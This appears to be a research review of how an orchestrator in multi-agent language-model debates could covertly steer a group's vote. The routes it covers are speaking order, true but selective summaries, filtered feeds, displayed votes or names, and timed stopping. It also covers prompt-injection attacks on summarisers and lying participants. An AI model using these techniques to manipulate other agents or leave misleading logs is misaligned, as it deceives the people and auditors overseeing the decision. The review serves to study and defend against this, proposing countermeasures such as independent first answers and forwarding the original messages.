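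Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on the average scores for abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010). All three agents started out further to the right when the Republican opened and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. Bandaru and colleagues don't report how large the early differences were.

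These debates are a poor guide to a vote on suppliers because the agents never had to reach a decision and had assigned political identities, which probably pulled them back toward their usual positions. The advantage that Xu and colleagues found remained after four rounds, by which time agreement had largely levelled off. It's therefore unclear whether a longer discussion would weaken the advantage in a panel that has to choose. If it would, an orchestrator could preserve the advantage by ending the discussion early.

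Larger groups can depend even more on their first few members. The October 2026 experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* follows the design of Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. The researchers created 17 "worlds" for each of 13 models. One after another, agents picked four of the 48 songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one world, 1,440 agents knew nothing about anyone else's choices. In the other 16, which had 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Half of these 16 worlds also listed the songs in order of popularity.

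In the worlds with visible totals, the researchers tested whether the first 30 agents' choices or the songs' popularity in the independent world better predicted which songs would do well among later agents. The first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models when the list order was random, and for all 13 when songs were listed by popularity. Parallel worlds with the same model and songs often ended up with different favourites.

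The researchers also measured how far recommendations moved from those in the independent world. On average, the models moved about nine times as far as the people in the original study when only the totals were visible, and about four times as far when popular songs also came first. The comparison is rough, since people listened to music and the models only read lyrics. Models without built-in reasoning moved two to three times as far as reasoning models, and models with higher scores on a general intelligence index moved less. GPT-5 was close to the human level when popular songs came first.

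Chance decided who the first 30 agents were in this experiment. But each agent had a persona with favourite genres, so an orchestrator could try to make a particular song win by letting fans of its genre go first. Every recommendation in the log would still be sincere. The experiment did not test whether this would work. The agents also saw only totals, without any arguments, so the setting is closer to a textbook cascade than to a debate.

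### Agents that hardly ever switch

Other experiments suggest that debate rarely changes agents' answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave 50 survey questions on political and social issues to committees of two or three models. The models came from the GPT-5.6 family, in some cases together with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Members answered alone and then debated, and their last answer matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Honest agents in *MADBench*, who also answered alone first, rarely switched either.

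This stability is partly due to the members mostly agreeing anyway. Without any instruction about tone, members reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 65% to 92% of replies. Qian therefore ran a harder test, privately instructing one member to oppose what another had just said. The opposed member changed its option in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% when the debate ran without intervention, but it became much more likely to voice disagreement in return.

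Qian could also read the probabilities that two of the models assigned to each option. Given only the question, before the debate, Qwen3.8-27B assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once its own answer was part of the discussion, that probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Later arguments changed these probabilities very little, even when the other member disagreed.

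This suggests an explanation for the conflicting results. A model that has already given an answer may stick to it, while one that sees another model's answer first may adopt it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, only the first speaker answered without seeing another model's answer, whereas in Qian's experiment every model did so.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared debates in which models answer simultaneously in each round with debates in which they take turns. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs in both formats, discussing 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

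GPT-4.1 fits the explanation very well. In simultaneous debates, it changed its first verdict on only 3.1% of the posts against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. But when it spoke second, it usually went along with the other model. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66.1% of the posts when they answered separately, and on nearly 90% in the first round when Claude spoke first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each vote already cast for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2.

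The other models fit this pattern less well. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude second, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time, less often than when they answered separately. By the same estimate, earlier votes in a round had almost no effect on Claude (a factor of 1.03) and a strong effect on Gemini (5.2). DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to choose a different verdict from the one just given, with a factor of about 0.5. An orchestrator that assumed every model follows the first speaker could easily steer DeepSeek away from the intended verdict.

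In simultaneous debates, Claude and Gemini answered independently first but still revised their verdicts on 28% to 41% of all posts, including those on which the two models had agreed from the start. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on about 340 posts. Claude changed its verdict on roughly 83% of these, and GPT-4.1 on 9%. So answering independently first protects some models from influence much more than others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and all three models are now old.

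The type of question may matter too. Qian's questions had no correct answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that on questions with correct answers, one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the agreement came from agents reconsidering on a second pass or conforming to the answers they could see. Seeing the full debate increased agreement only a little.

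### Speaking later and appearing later

The claim that later opinions weigh more comes from *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The agents all answered alone, then read one another's answers in a single text and revised their own. The order of speaking therefore couldn't affect the first answers. The experiment varied where each opinion appeared in the text.

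Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents on logic puzzles with one round of revision, using the answer key to put the correct opinions last. This order raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 41.2% to 64.0% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 87.2% to 90.4%, while qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%. An orchestrator with a target answer could sort opinions the same way.

The method also worked for wrong answers. On three selected questions, the researchers showed a model 40 correct opinions and then added wrong ones at the end. About 20 wrong opinions, half the number of correct ones, were enough for what the researchers describe as a 50% change in the outcome. The models in this test were small (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters), and few real panels have 60 members.

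These findings are compatible with the first-speaker advantage. Xu and colleagues distinguish between speaking first, which can shape the answers others are about to give, and appearing last in a text, which makes an opinion the one the reader saw most recently. Both effects may occur in a sequential debate, since the last speaker of one round is also the most recent voice when the next round starts. The 21 points they report would then be what remains after the two effects partly cancel.

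An orchestrator that controls both speaking order and text position could have its preferred agent speak first and then place that agent's message last in what the others read. No experiment has tested this combination. Nor has anyone varied speaking order and text position separately with the same models and questions, which would be the clearest way to test the explanation.

### Is there a safe order?

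A good speaking order may protect a group from being misled by a bad one. One old idea is to let junior members speak first. The Talmud prescribes this for capital cases, so that junior judges give their opinions before senior ones can influence them.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) show in *Information aggregation in debate* that this rule can fail. They model experts who each speak once and want to look well informed. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong consensus assumes that the evidence is probably wrong and repeats the consensus. Language models don't have careers to protect, but the same mathematics applies to agents that simply try to be right.

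One of their examples has four experts, A, B, C and D, who are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. Evidence from A multiplies the odds of an answer by 5/3, from B by 9/5, from C by 25/9 and from D by 5. Suppose A, B and C have evidence for Birch and D has evidence for Alder. The combined factor is 25/3, or about 8.3, for Birch and 5 for Alder, so Birch is the better choice.

If the agents speak in order of seniority, A and B both say Birch, which makes the odds 3 to 1 in its favor. C's evidence can shift the odds by a factor of only about 2.8, too little to overturn them, so C would say Birch whatever it had found. The listeners know this and learn nothing from C. D then says Alder, and its evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 5, enough to make the group wrongly choose Alder. If D speaks before C, the odds after D are 5 to 3 in favor of Alder. C's evidence is now strong enough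 to change the answer, so the listeners learn from C's choice of Birch, and the group chooses Birch.

With five experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order always prevents them from following earlier speakers against their own evidence. Once the first two agree, the other three follow, even if all three hold evidence for the other side. This can happen even when each speaker is chosen based on what the earlier ones said. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that replacing one expert with a better one can make the group's decisions worse, even with the best speaking order for the new group.

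Choosing a speaking order is harder for an honest orchestrator than for a dishonest one that has collected the agents' views in advance. The honest orchestrator has to choose without knowing what evidence the agents hold, and no order is safe in every case. The dishonest one only has to find an order that produces the decision it wants in the case at hand.

### Collecting first answers simultaneously

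The simplest protection is to have every agent answer before it sees anyone else's answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this leads to the best possible decision if neither option is favored at the start and the decision-maker knows how reliable each expert is. In the software example, answering independently restores the three-to-two vote for Alder. It also adds little delay, because the agents can all work at the same time.

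Simultaneous answers work less well when everyone starts out strongly favouring one option, because a weakly informed expert will then repeat the common view. If a better-informed expert speaks first and disagrees, the group becomes less certain and the weaker expert's evidence becomes useful. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that a few experts might then speak openly before the rest answer simultaneously. This would be risky with an untrusted orchestrator, because it could choose which experts speak first.

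The agents' first answers are also worth recording. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a verification step corrected mistakes when it came before the debate but had no effect afterwards, because by then the agents no longer disagreed. A log that contains only the final round of a cascade shows all five agents agreeing. If the log also includes their first answers, an auditor can see that three of them started on the other side.

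A group can still benefit from talking after its members give their first answers simultaneously. But answering this way won't keep a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet from giving way to others later, or remove the effect of an argument's position in a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers a simple way to address the position effect, by presenting the arguments in one order in the first round and in reverse in the second. Shuffling them separately for each reader would be another option.

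Haddadan and Gao suggest adding a few "stubborn" agents that report only their own evidence. In their model, a very small number of them is enough to break cascades and identify the top few items in a ranking. An orchestrator could easily create such an agent by never showing it the other answers. It would have only one vote, though, so in a panel of five it would mainly serve as a warning that the others may be following one another.

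If the orchestrator collects the agents' first answers, it learns what it needs to arrange a cascade or sort the opinions in a text. Ordinary code should therefore collect and store the answers, and it should draw the speaking order at random before any come in.

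## What the orchestrator relays and summarises

Even if ordinary code collects the agents' first answers, something still has to pass them on, and agents often receive a summary instead of the full exchange. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) finds a summariser in 21.9% of debate systems. The summariser shortens the text agents must read or gives whoever decides a compact record. In one format that Zhang and colleagues describe, all the agents answer at once, an extra model summarises the round, and the summary is added to every agent's history.

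The survey lists systems in which the agent that summarises the discussion also leads it and judges the result, and one in which the moderator also filters which contributions go forward. An orchestrator with all these jobs decides what the agents know about one another.

Suppose the legal agent writes: "I would accept Birch's contract once Birch removes the automatic renewal. Alder's contract needs no changes." Before the other agents read this, the orchestrator can do four things to it without stating anything false:

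- Leave out the second sentence.
- Move the message, for example to the middle of a long digest.
- Reword it as "The legal agent would accept Birch's contract after one change."
- Show or hide the fact that the legal agent wrote it, and how many agents have voted for Birch so far.

### A true summary that hides the better option

Three agents have to choose between Alder and Birch, and they give every fact equal weight. All three know the same two facts in Birch's favour, and each also knows one fact in Alder's favour that the others don't.

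| Agent | Facts for Birch | Fact for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Price agent | Lower price, earlier start | Alder's price is fixed for five years |
| Security agent | Lower price, earlier start | Alder has never had a breach |
| Legal agent | Lower price, earlier start | The company can leave Alder's contract at any time |

Each agent knows the same two facts in favour of Birch and one fact in favour of Alder, so on its own it prefers Birch. Together the agents know two facts for Birch and three for Alder, so they would choose Alder if they pooled everything.

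The orchestrator, which favours Birch, sends the agents this summary: "All three agents report that Birch is cheaper and can start earlier." The summary is true and selects the points with the most support, but it contains nothing new to the agents, so all three stay with Birch.

The orchestrator can keep Alder from a clear majority by withholding just one of the three facts that favour it. If the orchestrator passes on the price and security agents' facts but leaves out the legal agent's, the legal agent sees Alder ahead by three to two. The price and security agents each know two facts for each side, so they see a tie.

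Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a task Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Groups of people often fail at it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* that people rely on what everyone already knows and look for support for their first preference. An orchestrator that repeats only the shared facts would therefore be doing what people often do by mistake, so its motive would be hard to prove.

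An auditor who checks a summary sentence by sentence will not find a missing fact because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains, the omission leaves no words to inspect. The paper's method is to change one fact in the source, for instance by replacing "never had a breach" with "had two breaches", and measure how much this changes the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should change more if the summary covers that fact.

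Given one covered fact and one omitted fact, this method ranks them correctly about 76% to 83% of the time. The best alternative tested, which used only the text, scored 64%, and guessing would give 50%. The auditor also has to choose which facts to test, so somebody still has to read the original messages or have a list of what matters.

### Facts that disappear without any help

Facts also drop out of discussions even when nobody is hiding anything. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many, using 710 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each one into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change how someone would judge the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial yes or no position, and the group then talked for three rounds. After each round, GPT-5 checked which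 facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

Before the discussion, the agents together stated practically all the critical facts. This is how many were still in at least one agent's message after three rounds, when every agent could read every other:

| Model | Reddit conflicts | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 71.5% |

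Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their answers for three rounds without reading one another's, the share of critical facts they kept from the news stories fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 points in the full discussion. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions further apart but made little difference to how many facts they kept. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for groups that mixed three GPT models.

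The numbers measure what agents wrote, which may not be all they knew. An agent may leave out a fact because another has already mentioned it. GPT-4.1 also writes briefly, averaging 87 words when asked what a news article was about, compared with 146 for Gemini. But an agent that gets only a digest of the latest round never sees the earlier messages, so it can miss a fact the others left out of that round, even if they knew it.

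An orchestrator could exploit this by waiting. By the third round, most of the inconvenient details may already be missing from even a faithful summary, and the facts that survive tend to be more general. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader about the original story. When these were the facts that at least one agent still mentioned, the answer was yes for 58.4% of the news stories and 64.5% of the Reddit cases. When they were only the facts that every agent still mentioned, it was yes for about 90% and 97%. Much of the difference must be due to how few facts met the stricter condition. Even so, "summarise the points everyone agrees on" is an ordinary instruction, and it would produce a list of the stricter kind.

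The losses may also lead to wrong decisions. Wan and colleagues had a group of agents discuss Reddit cases on which people overwhelmingly agreed and which a single model with all the facts judged correctly. The group got 19.2% of them wrong. The experiment doesn't show that the missing facts caused these errors, since talking to other agents can mislead a model in other ways.

### One participant who lies

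Wan and colleagues also added a malicious agent to discussions of the news stories, as an ordinary participant with no control over the summaries. It received misinformation as its evidence and took the opposite side from the other agents, who had true facts. GPT-4.1 could recognise all of these falsehoods when it read the full article. Yet after the discussion, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the misinformation, and only 12.6% of the groups that picked it up early had dropped it by the end.

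Wan and colleagues report that the honest agents also retained fewer of the critical facts, 19.3% compared with 46.5% without the malicious agent. This comparison probably overstates the attack's effect, because the test used news stories and 46.5% is the figure for the Reddit conflicts. Their main results give 32.2% for news stories, and a fall from 32.2% to 19.3% would still be substantial.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes an even larger effect from one deceptive participant. Three models each worked through 120 stories in which the agents had seen different parts of the events. Two agents had seen the decisive part. When both were honest, a majority of the group voted for the truth in 72.5% of runs. When one lied, that fell to 14.2%, even though the other gave the same truthful testimony and the count excluded the liar's vote.

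Both experiments involve false statements, so neither is an example of steering. An orchestrator that dropped a key witness's message would remove true evidence without adding a lie. This would presumably do less damage, but neither study measured the difference.

### Dissent that never reaches the group

In Mansuri and colleagues' model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider when others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering moves agents toward the correct answer.

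Suppose nearly everyone in a large group is wrong. Each round then multiplies the small correct minority by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c is below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, values from one of the simulations, the group can recover as long as agents withhold less than about 55% of their dissent.

The model is easy to extend to an orchestrator that suppresses dissent after the agents have voiced it. If the agents always speak up, and an agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer with probability r, the correct minority shrinks when the orchestrator drops more than a share 2 − 1/r of the dissenting messages. In the same simulation r is 0.8, so the orchestrator would have to drop more than three quarters of them. This is harder than getting the agents to hold back by themselves, because an agent that has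 spoken up doesn't persuade itself to adopt the majority's answer. With r = 0.6, dropping just over a third would be enough. In a panel of five with one dissenter, the orchestrator only has to drop one message.

To test their model, Mansuri and colleagues gave nine language models a hidden-profile task. In each round, an agent could state a recommendation and share at most one private clue. The more the withholding rate exceeded the critical rate, the less the groups gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of tasks but was unclear on a fourth, MuSiQue. Telling agents to value cohesion made them withhold more, so an orchestrator that writes their instructions could suppress dissent before there is any to leave out of a summary.

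In a follow-up with four of the models, the researchers set the withholding rate themselves. When every agent that disagreed had to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost vanished. An orchestrator that changed agents' answers in this way would be falsifying them, but leaving the dissenting answers out of the digest would hide them from its readers just as well. The result is therefore some indirect evidence for what omission could do. Forcing all agents to speak up helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already said in public what they answered in private.

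Agents can also state their opinions without sharing their evidence. The models that reason before they answer withheld their opinions less often, but mainly shared clues that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, more often shared enough clues to identify the answer and gained more from discussion. Groups almost never answered correctly without enough shared clues, so an orchestrator could prevent a correct answer by withholding a single decisive one. The agents' selective sharing also gives the orchestrator an excuse for a one-sided summary, which may simply reflect what they chose to share.

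### Does a digest itself push agents together?

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, compared five ways of organising a discussion. Groups of five GPT-4o-mini agents discussed 40 news cases, and another model split their messages into individual claims. In two of the formats, both based on the Delphi method for consulting experts, a moderator compiled the answers into anonymous feedback between rounds. In another format, brainwriting, agents passed ideas along separate paths.

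Without extra instructions about what to contribute, the Delphi groups agreed more than groups in a free discussion (0.497 against 0.371 on a scale from 0 to 1) and made fewer distinct claims (10.9 against 13.5 on average). Brainwriting groups agreed less than either, at 0.302, and made more distinct claims, at 14.3.

The moderator's digest probably didn't cause the Delphi groups' higher agreement and narrower range of claims. The nominal group technique, which also repeatedly pools everyone's answers but doesn't use that moderator, produced slightly more agreement (0.518) and slightly fewer distinct claims (10.4). The Delphi groups also retained a little more of the original news than the free-discussion groups, and they agreed less than those groups when Jiang and colleagues added each method's full instructions. An honestly compiled digest therefore needn't be worse than the full exchange.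 The discussions didn't end in a vote, so they can't show whether a narrower range of claims would have changed a decision.

### Choosing what an agent reads

An orchestrator can control what agents read without writing a summary, by selecting which original messages to pass on. Search engines and social feeds do this too. In *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, Usman (2026) tested how selection affects a model's choice. A model scrolled through ten batches of five posts, reacted to each post, and then advised a company whether to bring staff back to the office, go hybrid or go fully remote. Usman changed only which posts the model saw, and none of them contained an instruction.

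The first version of the paper, from June 2026, covers 2,785 such decisions and related ones. With a random mix of posts, Llama 3.2-3B recommended remote work in all 20 runs. When every post favoured the office, it recommended remote work in 10 of 20 runs, and in 1 of 20 when the posts were by a different writer. One-sided posts raised support for introducing a universal basic income from 5% to 100%. Gemma 4 also shifted on several questions, while two Qwen models hardly changed their advice about remote work.

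One or two posts favouring the office in a feed of five had little effect. Llama recommended remote work in every run with one such post and in 90% of runs with two. The "balanced" feed that the paper presents as a defence has two office posts in five, so it is a weaker version of the attack. The numbers are also rough. When all five posts favoured the office, 50% of recommendations were for remote work in one experiment and 65% in another.

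A revised version from October 2026 is more cautious and withdraws the claim that one-sided posts change a model's decision only when it has no firm default. It also reports that selecting one-sided posts shifted a small model's decisions, but reordering the same posts did not. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that order mattered when they put correct opinions last, so the effect of reordering seems to depend on the model and the task.

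The revision tested three other open models on six related questions each. Granite 4 moved by as much as a full step, for example from remote to hybrid. In two of the 18 combinations, the model clearly moved away from the side that the selected posts supported, so an orchestrator could get the opposite of what it wanted. Warning models that an untrusted system had selected the documents didn't reliably help. Three versions of GPT-5.6 Codex showed no statistically significant shifts after a correction for the number of tests, although one, Sol, moved by 0.4 of a step on how to assess employees' performance. Stronger models seem much harder to steer this way when they already know the arguments. But the posts contained familiar opinions about office work, and a model can't fill in information it has no access to, such as the result of a security test that only another agent has run.

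An orchestrator can also select by author and always pass on the same one or two agents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, calculate how much independent information a group then uses. If qᵢ is the weight of agent i's initial opinion in the group's final estimate, and the weights add up to 1, the effective number of opinions is

N = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

Five agents with equal weight count as five, but they count as only 2.5 if one has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. Liu and colleagues prove that this effective number, N, stays below 8 however large the group is, when every agent's attention is narrow enough and falls on the same prominent agent. In their experiments, a program showed each agent only the peers that carried most weight for it, and narrower selections made groups herd. The program gave more weight to well-connected agents and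 had no preferred answer, but an orchestrator could use the same mechanism to favour agents that back Birch.

An orchestrator could also choose what to relay by popularity. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), ranking posts by other agents' votes made the agents' final posts more similar in wording. The ranking didn't consistently suppress minority views across models, so similar wording doesn't necessarily mean that agents have changed their minds.

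### Showing votes and names

Seeing the votes can influence agents even when they already have all the arguments. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, visible votes helped whichever answer got the first vote, but the size of the effect varied widely with the model that wrote the answer. When the first vote went to GPT-5's answer, that answer won 40% of the time with hidden votes and 80% with visible ones. The increase was 17 percentage points for Claude's answers and 9 for Grok's.

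In the logs, some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for their vote. Tian and colleagues conclude that visible votes speed up agreement but can make it premature. This resembles a cascade, but the agents also saw each voter's reasons, so some may have followed a good argument rather than the majority.

Agents voted for themselves more often when they could see which model had written each answer. GPT-5's self-voting rate rose from 81.0% to 88.4%. In 43 of the 46 ties that occurred with names shown, at least two agents had voted for themselves, compared with 22 such ties when the answers were anonymous. An orchestrator might therefore show the votes to get a quick majority for an early favourite, or show the names to get a deadlock it could break itself.

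Model names can also sway the orchestrator. Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators adopted advice 70.8% of the time when the model names shown to them were swapped, up from 56.2%. If agents respond similarly, an orchestrator could name the author of a weak argument when a respected model really wrote it, and leave good arguments anonymous.

The orchestrator can also choose when to report a running vote count. After two votes, "Two agents have voted for Birch and none for Alder" may be true but badly misleading about the final result. The orchestrator could show this count to an undecided agent and hide it from a stubborn one.

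### A hostile summariser

No published experiment seems to have tested a summariser that is deliberately biased but reports only true things. The evidence on omission comes from honest discussions, lying participants and one-sided selections of posts, so we can only infer how far such a summariser could push a panel like the one choosing a supplier. Agents that correctly allow for what the orchestrator may have left out should be harder to steer, and mathematics limits how far the orchestrator can move them on average.

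Earlier work has raised this idea. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a truthful and sufficient report as one that preserves everything relevant to the task, and calls a departure from that standard strategic if the departure benefits the sender and harms the system. The paper identifies agents that relay or store information for others as a particular concern. The attacker in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) also sits between the agents, but it falsifies what they said by intercepting and changing their messages.

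One of the messages being summarised can also manipulate an honest summariser. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, studied tools that turn several people's opinions into one group statement. They took opinions on 62 policy questions, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, from a British experiment and replaced one opinion in each group with an attack. Some attacks ordered the model to ignore its task, while others used invented statistics, false authorities or emotional appeals.

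An attack counted as a success if it moved the statement between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity, even in a direction the attacker didn't want. The researchers used only cases in which the original statement had matched the majority's view. All three models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) were widely vulnerable, especially to attacks that sounded rational and resembled instructions. A combination of defences reduced the success rate to nearly zero among statements that took a clear side. Its first step, a detector, caught 99.31% of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions. Gudiño and colleagues warn, however, that attackers could adapt to a detector they know about.

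These were small models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current ones. A successful attack of this kind also makes the summary false, so comparing the summary with the opinions would expose the attack, but the attacker only needs to be one of the participants.

### Keeping the original messages

A simple protection is to send the original messages along with the summary. In the hidden-profile example, each agent would then see all three facts in Alder's favour, whatever the summary left out. Ordinary code should deliver the originals, because an orchestrator that chooses what goes into the summary could also choose which messages to pass on.

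The amount the models have to read depends mostly on the size of the group. The table shows the total number of words that all the models, including the summariser, have to read in one round if each agent's reply has 500 words and a summary has 200.

| What agents receive | Five agents | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| Original messages only | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| Both | 13,500 | 204,000 |

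With n agents, the total amount of text they receive grows in proportion to n for the summary and to n(n − 1) for the original replies. A panel of five can easily handle both, since each agent would have received only 6,000 words of the others' replies after three rounds. With twenty agents there is much more to read, and agents may overlook parts of a long text or rely on the summary instead. The originals can also carry planted instructions directly to every agent.

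The agents being summarised could instead approve the summary before the orchestrator sends it. In the British experiment that Gudiño and colleagues drew on, groups of about five people similarly criticised the model's draft statements and then chose a final one. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Gudiño and colleagues used only the opinions from the experiment's first stage, so they didn't test whether such criticism would catch an attack.

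For five agents, an approval round adds about 1,000 words of reading, plus a short reply from each and a delay. The orchestrator's question affects whether the agents catch omissions. If the orchestrator asks the security agent whether the statement about Birch's price is accurate, the agent will say yes. If it asks whether the summary leaves out anything important, the agent should notice that Alder's clean record is missing, though a model that tends to agree might still approve the summary. Code would also have to collect the approvals and stop the summary from going out when an author objects.

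Wan and colleagues suggest a shared evidence ledger, explicit tracking of caveats, and a check before the group settles on an answer. Agents could add each fact once, in their own words, and code could show the full list to everyone in every round. Their news stories had 8.2 critical facts on average, so at 20 words per fact the ledger would be about 164 words long, shorter than the 200-word summary. Nobody has tested whether such a ledger works against a hostile orchestrator, and agents would still have to recognise which of their facts belong in it.

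## When the discussion is stopped

Even if every agent reads every message in full, someone has to decide when to end the discussion. An orchestrator with that power can let the discussion continue while its preferred option is behind and stop it once that option is ahead.

Suppose two of the five agents prefer Birch to Alder at the start, three do after the first round of debate, and two do after the second. An orchestrator that favors Birch can call the vote after the first round, and one that favors Alder can wait until after the second. Either way, a reader of the log would see an ordinary debate and an honest vote. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. For example, a researcher who checks the data after every new participant and stops at the first significant result will often find effects that don't exist.

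Nobody seems to have tested an orchestrator that chooses when to stop a discussion in order to steer the decision. The existing work consists of a theorem about how opinions move in a debate, some economic theory, and experiments in which systems stopped too early because of a rule that wasn't designed to steer the outcome, a mistake, or a false signal from another agent.

### Debate as a fair game

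How much the orchestrator can gain depends on how opinions change between rounds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each option. An agent with 3 counts for Birch and 7 for Alder answers "Birch" with a probability of 30%. After each round it adds one count for every answer it has read, including its own. Its new belief in Birch is

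(a + c) / (S + n)

where a is its old count for Birch, S is the total of its old counts, n is the number of answers it read and c is how many of those were for Birch.

If five agents with these same counts all read one another, an average of 1.5 of the five answers will be for Birch, which gives a new belief of (3 + 1.5) / (10 + 5), or 30% again. The belief does move in any single debate. There is a 13% chance that exactly three agents answer "Birch", which raises everyone's belief to 40%, and a 17% chance that none do, which lowers it to 20%. But the average of all the possible next beliefs is always the current belief. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

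The theorem requires symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a line or ring that read only their neighbours may not. If the agents start with different beliefs, their individual beliefs may drift, but the group's overall belief is still a martingale as long as all the agents read one another and every agent has the same total number of counts.

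Choi and colleagues state the theorem for the correct answer, but their proof does not depend on the answer being correct, so the theorem applies equally to any option an orchestrator wants.

They also ran debates between five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions. A vote before any debate got 76.9% of the answers right with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama, while the best debate format got only 73.8% and 69.9%. The average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

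These averages are a poor guide to a single decision, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An orchestrator steering the supplier vote has only one outcome to influence, and it may be able to see which supplier is gaining support.

The format in which a central agent combined the others' answers in every round also behaved quite differently. With Llama, accuracy on medical questions fell from 69.5% after two rounds to 58.5% after five. With Qwen, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 43% to 55%. So the stopping time mattered a lot in this format, which most resembles a panel with an orchestrator, even though nobody was choosing it to steer the result.

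### The most an orchestrator can gain

Suppose belief in Birch starts at p and is a martingale, and the orchestrator stops the discussion as soon as the belief reaches q. Let s be the chance that it ever reaches q.

1. In a fair game, no plan for when to stop changes the average result. The average belief at the end is therefore still p.
2. Successful discussions end with a belief of at least q, and the others can't end below zero. The average is therefore at least s × q.
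3. It follows that s × q can't be more than p, so

s ≤ p / q

In a simplified, hypothetical panel of ten agents, three initially favor Birch. One vote changes at each step, and Birch is equally likely to gain or lose a vote. If the discussion runs until everyone agrees, Birch wins 30% of the time (3/10). If an orchestrator that favors Birch instead stops the discussion as soon as Birch has six votes, Birch wins 50% of the time (3/6), even though the orchestrator hasn't influenced any votes.

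Limiting the length of the discussion reduces this gain. Birch wins 34% of the time if the orchestrator can stop the discussion at any point up to the ninth change of vote, compared with 25% if the panel always votes after exactly nine changes.

The game may also not be fair, because one side's arguments may be more persuasive. This is what happens, with no limit on length, when the changes tend to go one way:

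| Chance that a change favours Birch | Stop at six votes for Birch | Run until unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 77% | 72% |

If the agents are moving toward Birch anyway, the orchestrator has little need to choose when to stop. Stopping early helps most, compared with letting the discussion finish, when the arguments are going against Birch and it can gain at most a temporary lead. The limit of p/q still holds in that case, but not when the discussion tends to move toward Birch.

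An orchestrator can also exceed the limit by waiting for a lucky vote. In the model used by Choi and colleagues, beliefs form the martingale, but each agent draws a new answer from its belief in every round. Suppose five agents have beliefs that hardly change, and each answers "Birch" 30% of the time. Birch gets a majority in any given round only 16% of the time. An orchestrator that can take a vote after each round and stop once Birch has a majority succeeds 59% of the time within five rounds and 83% within ten. Applying the limit p/q to vote shares would wrongly give a maximum of 50%.

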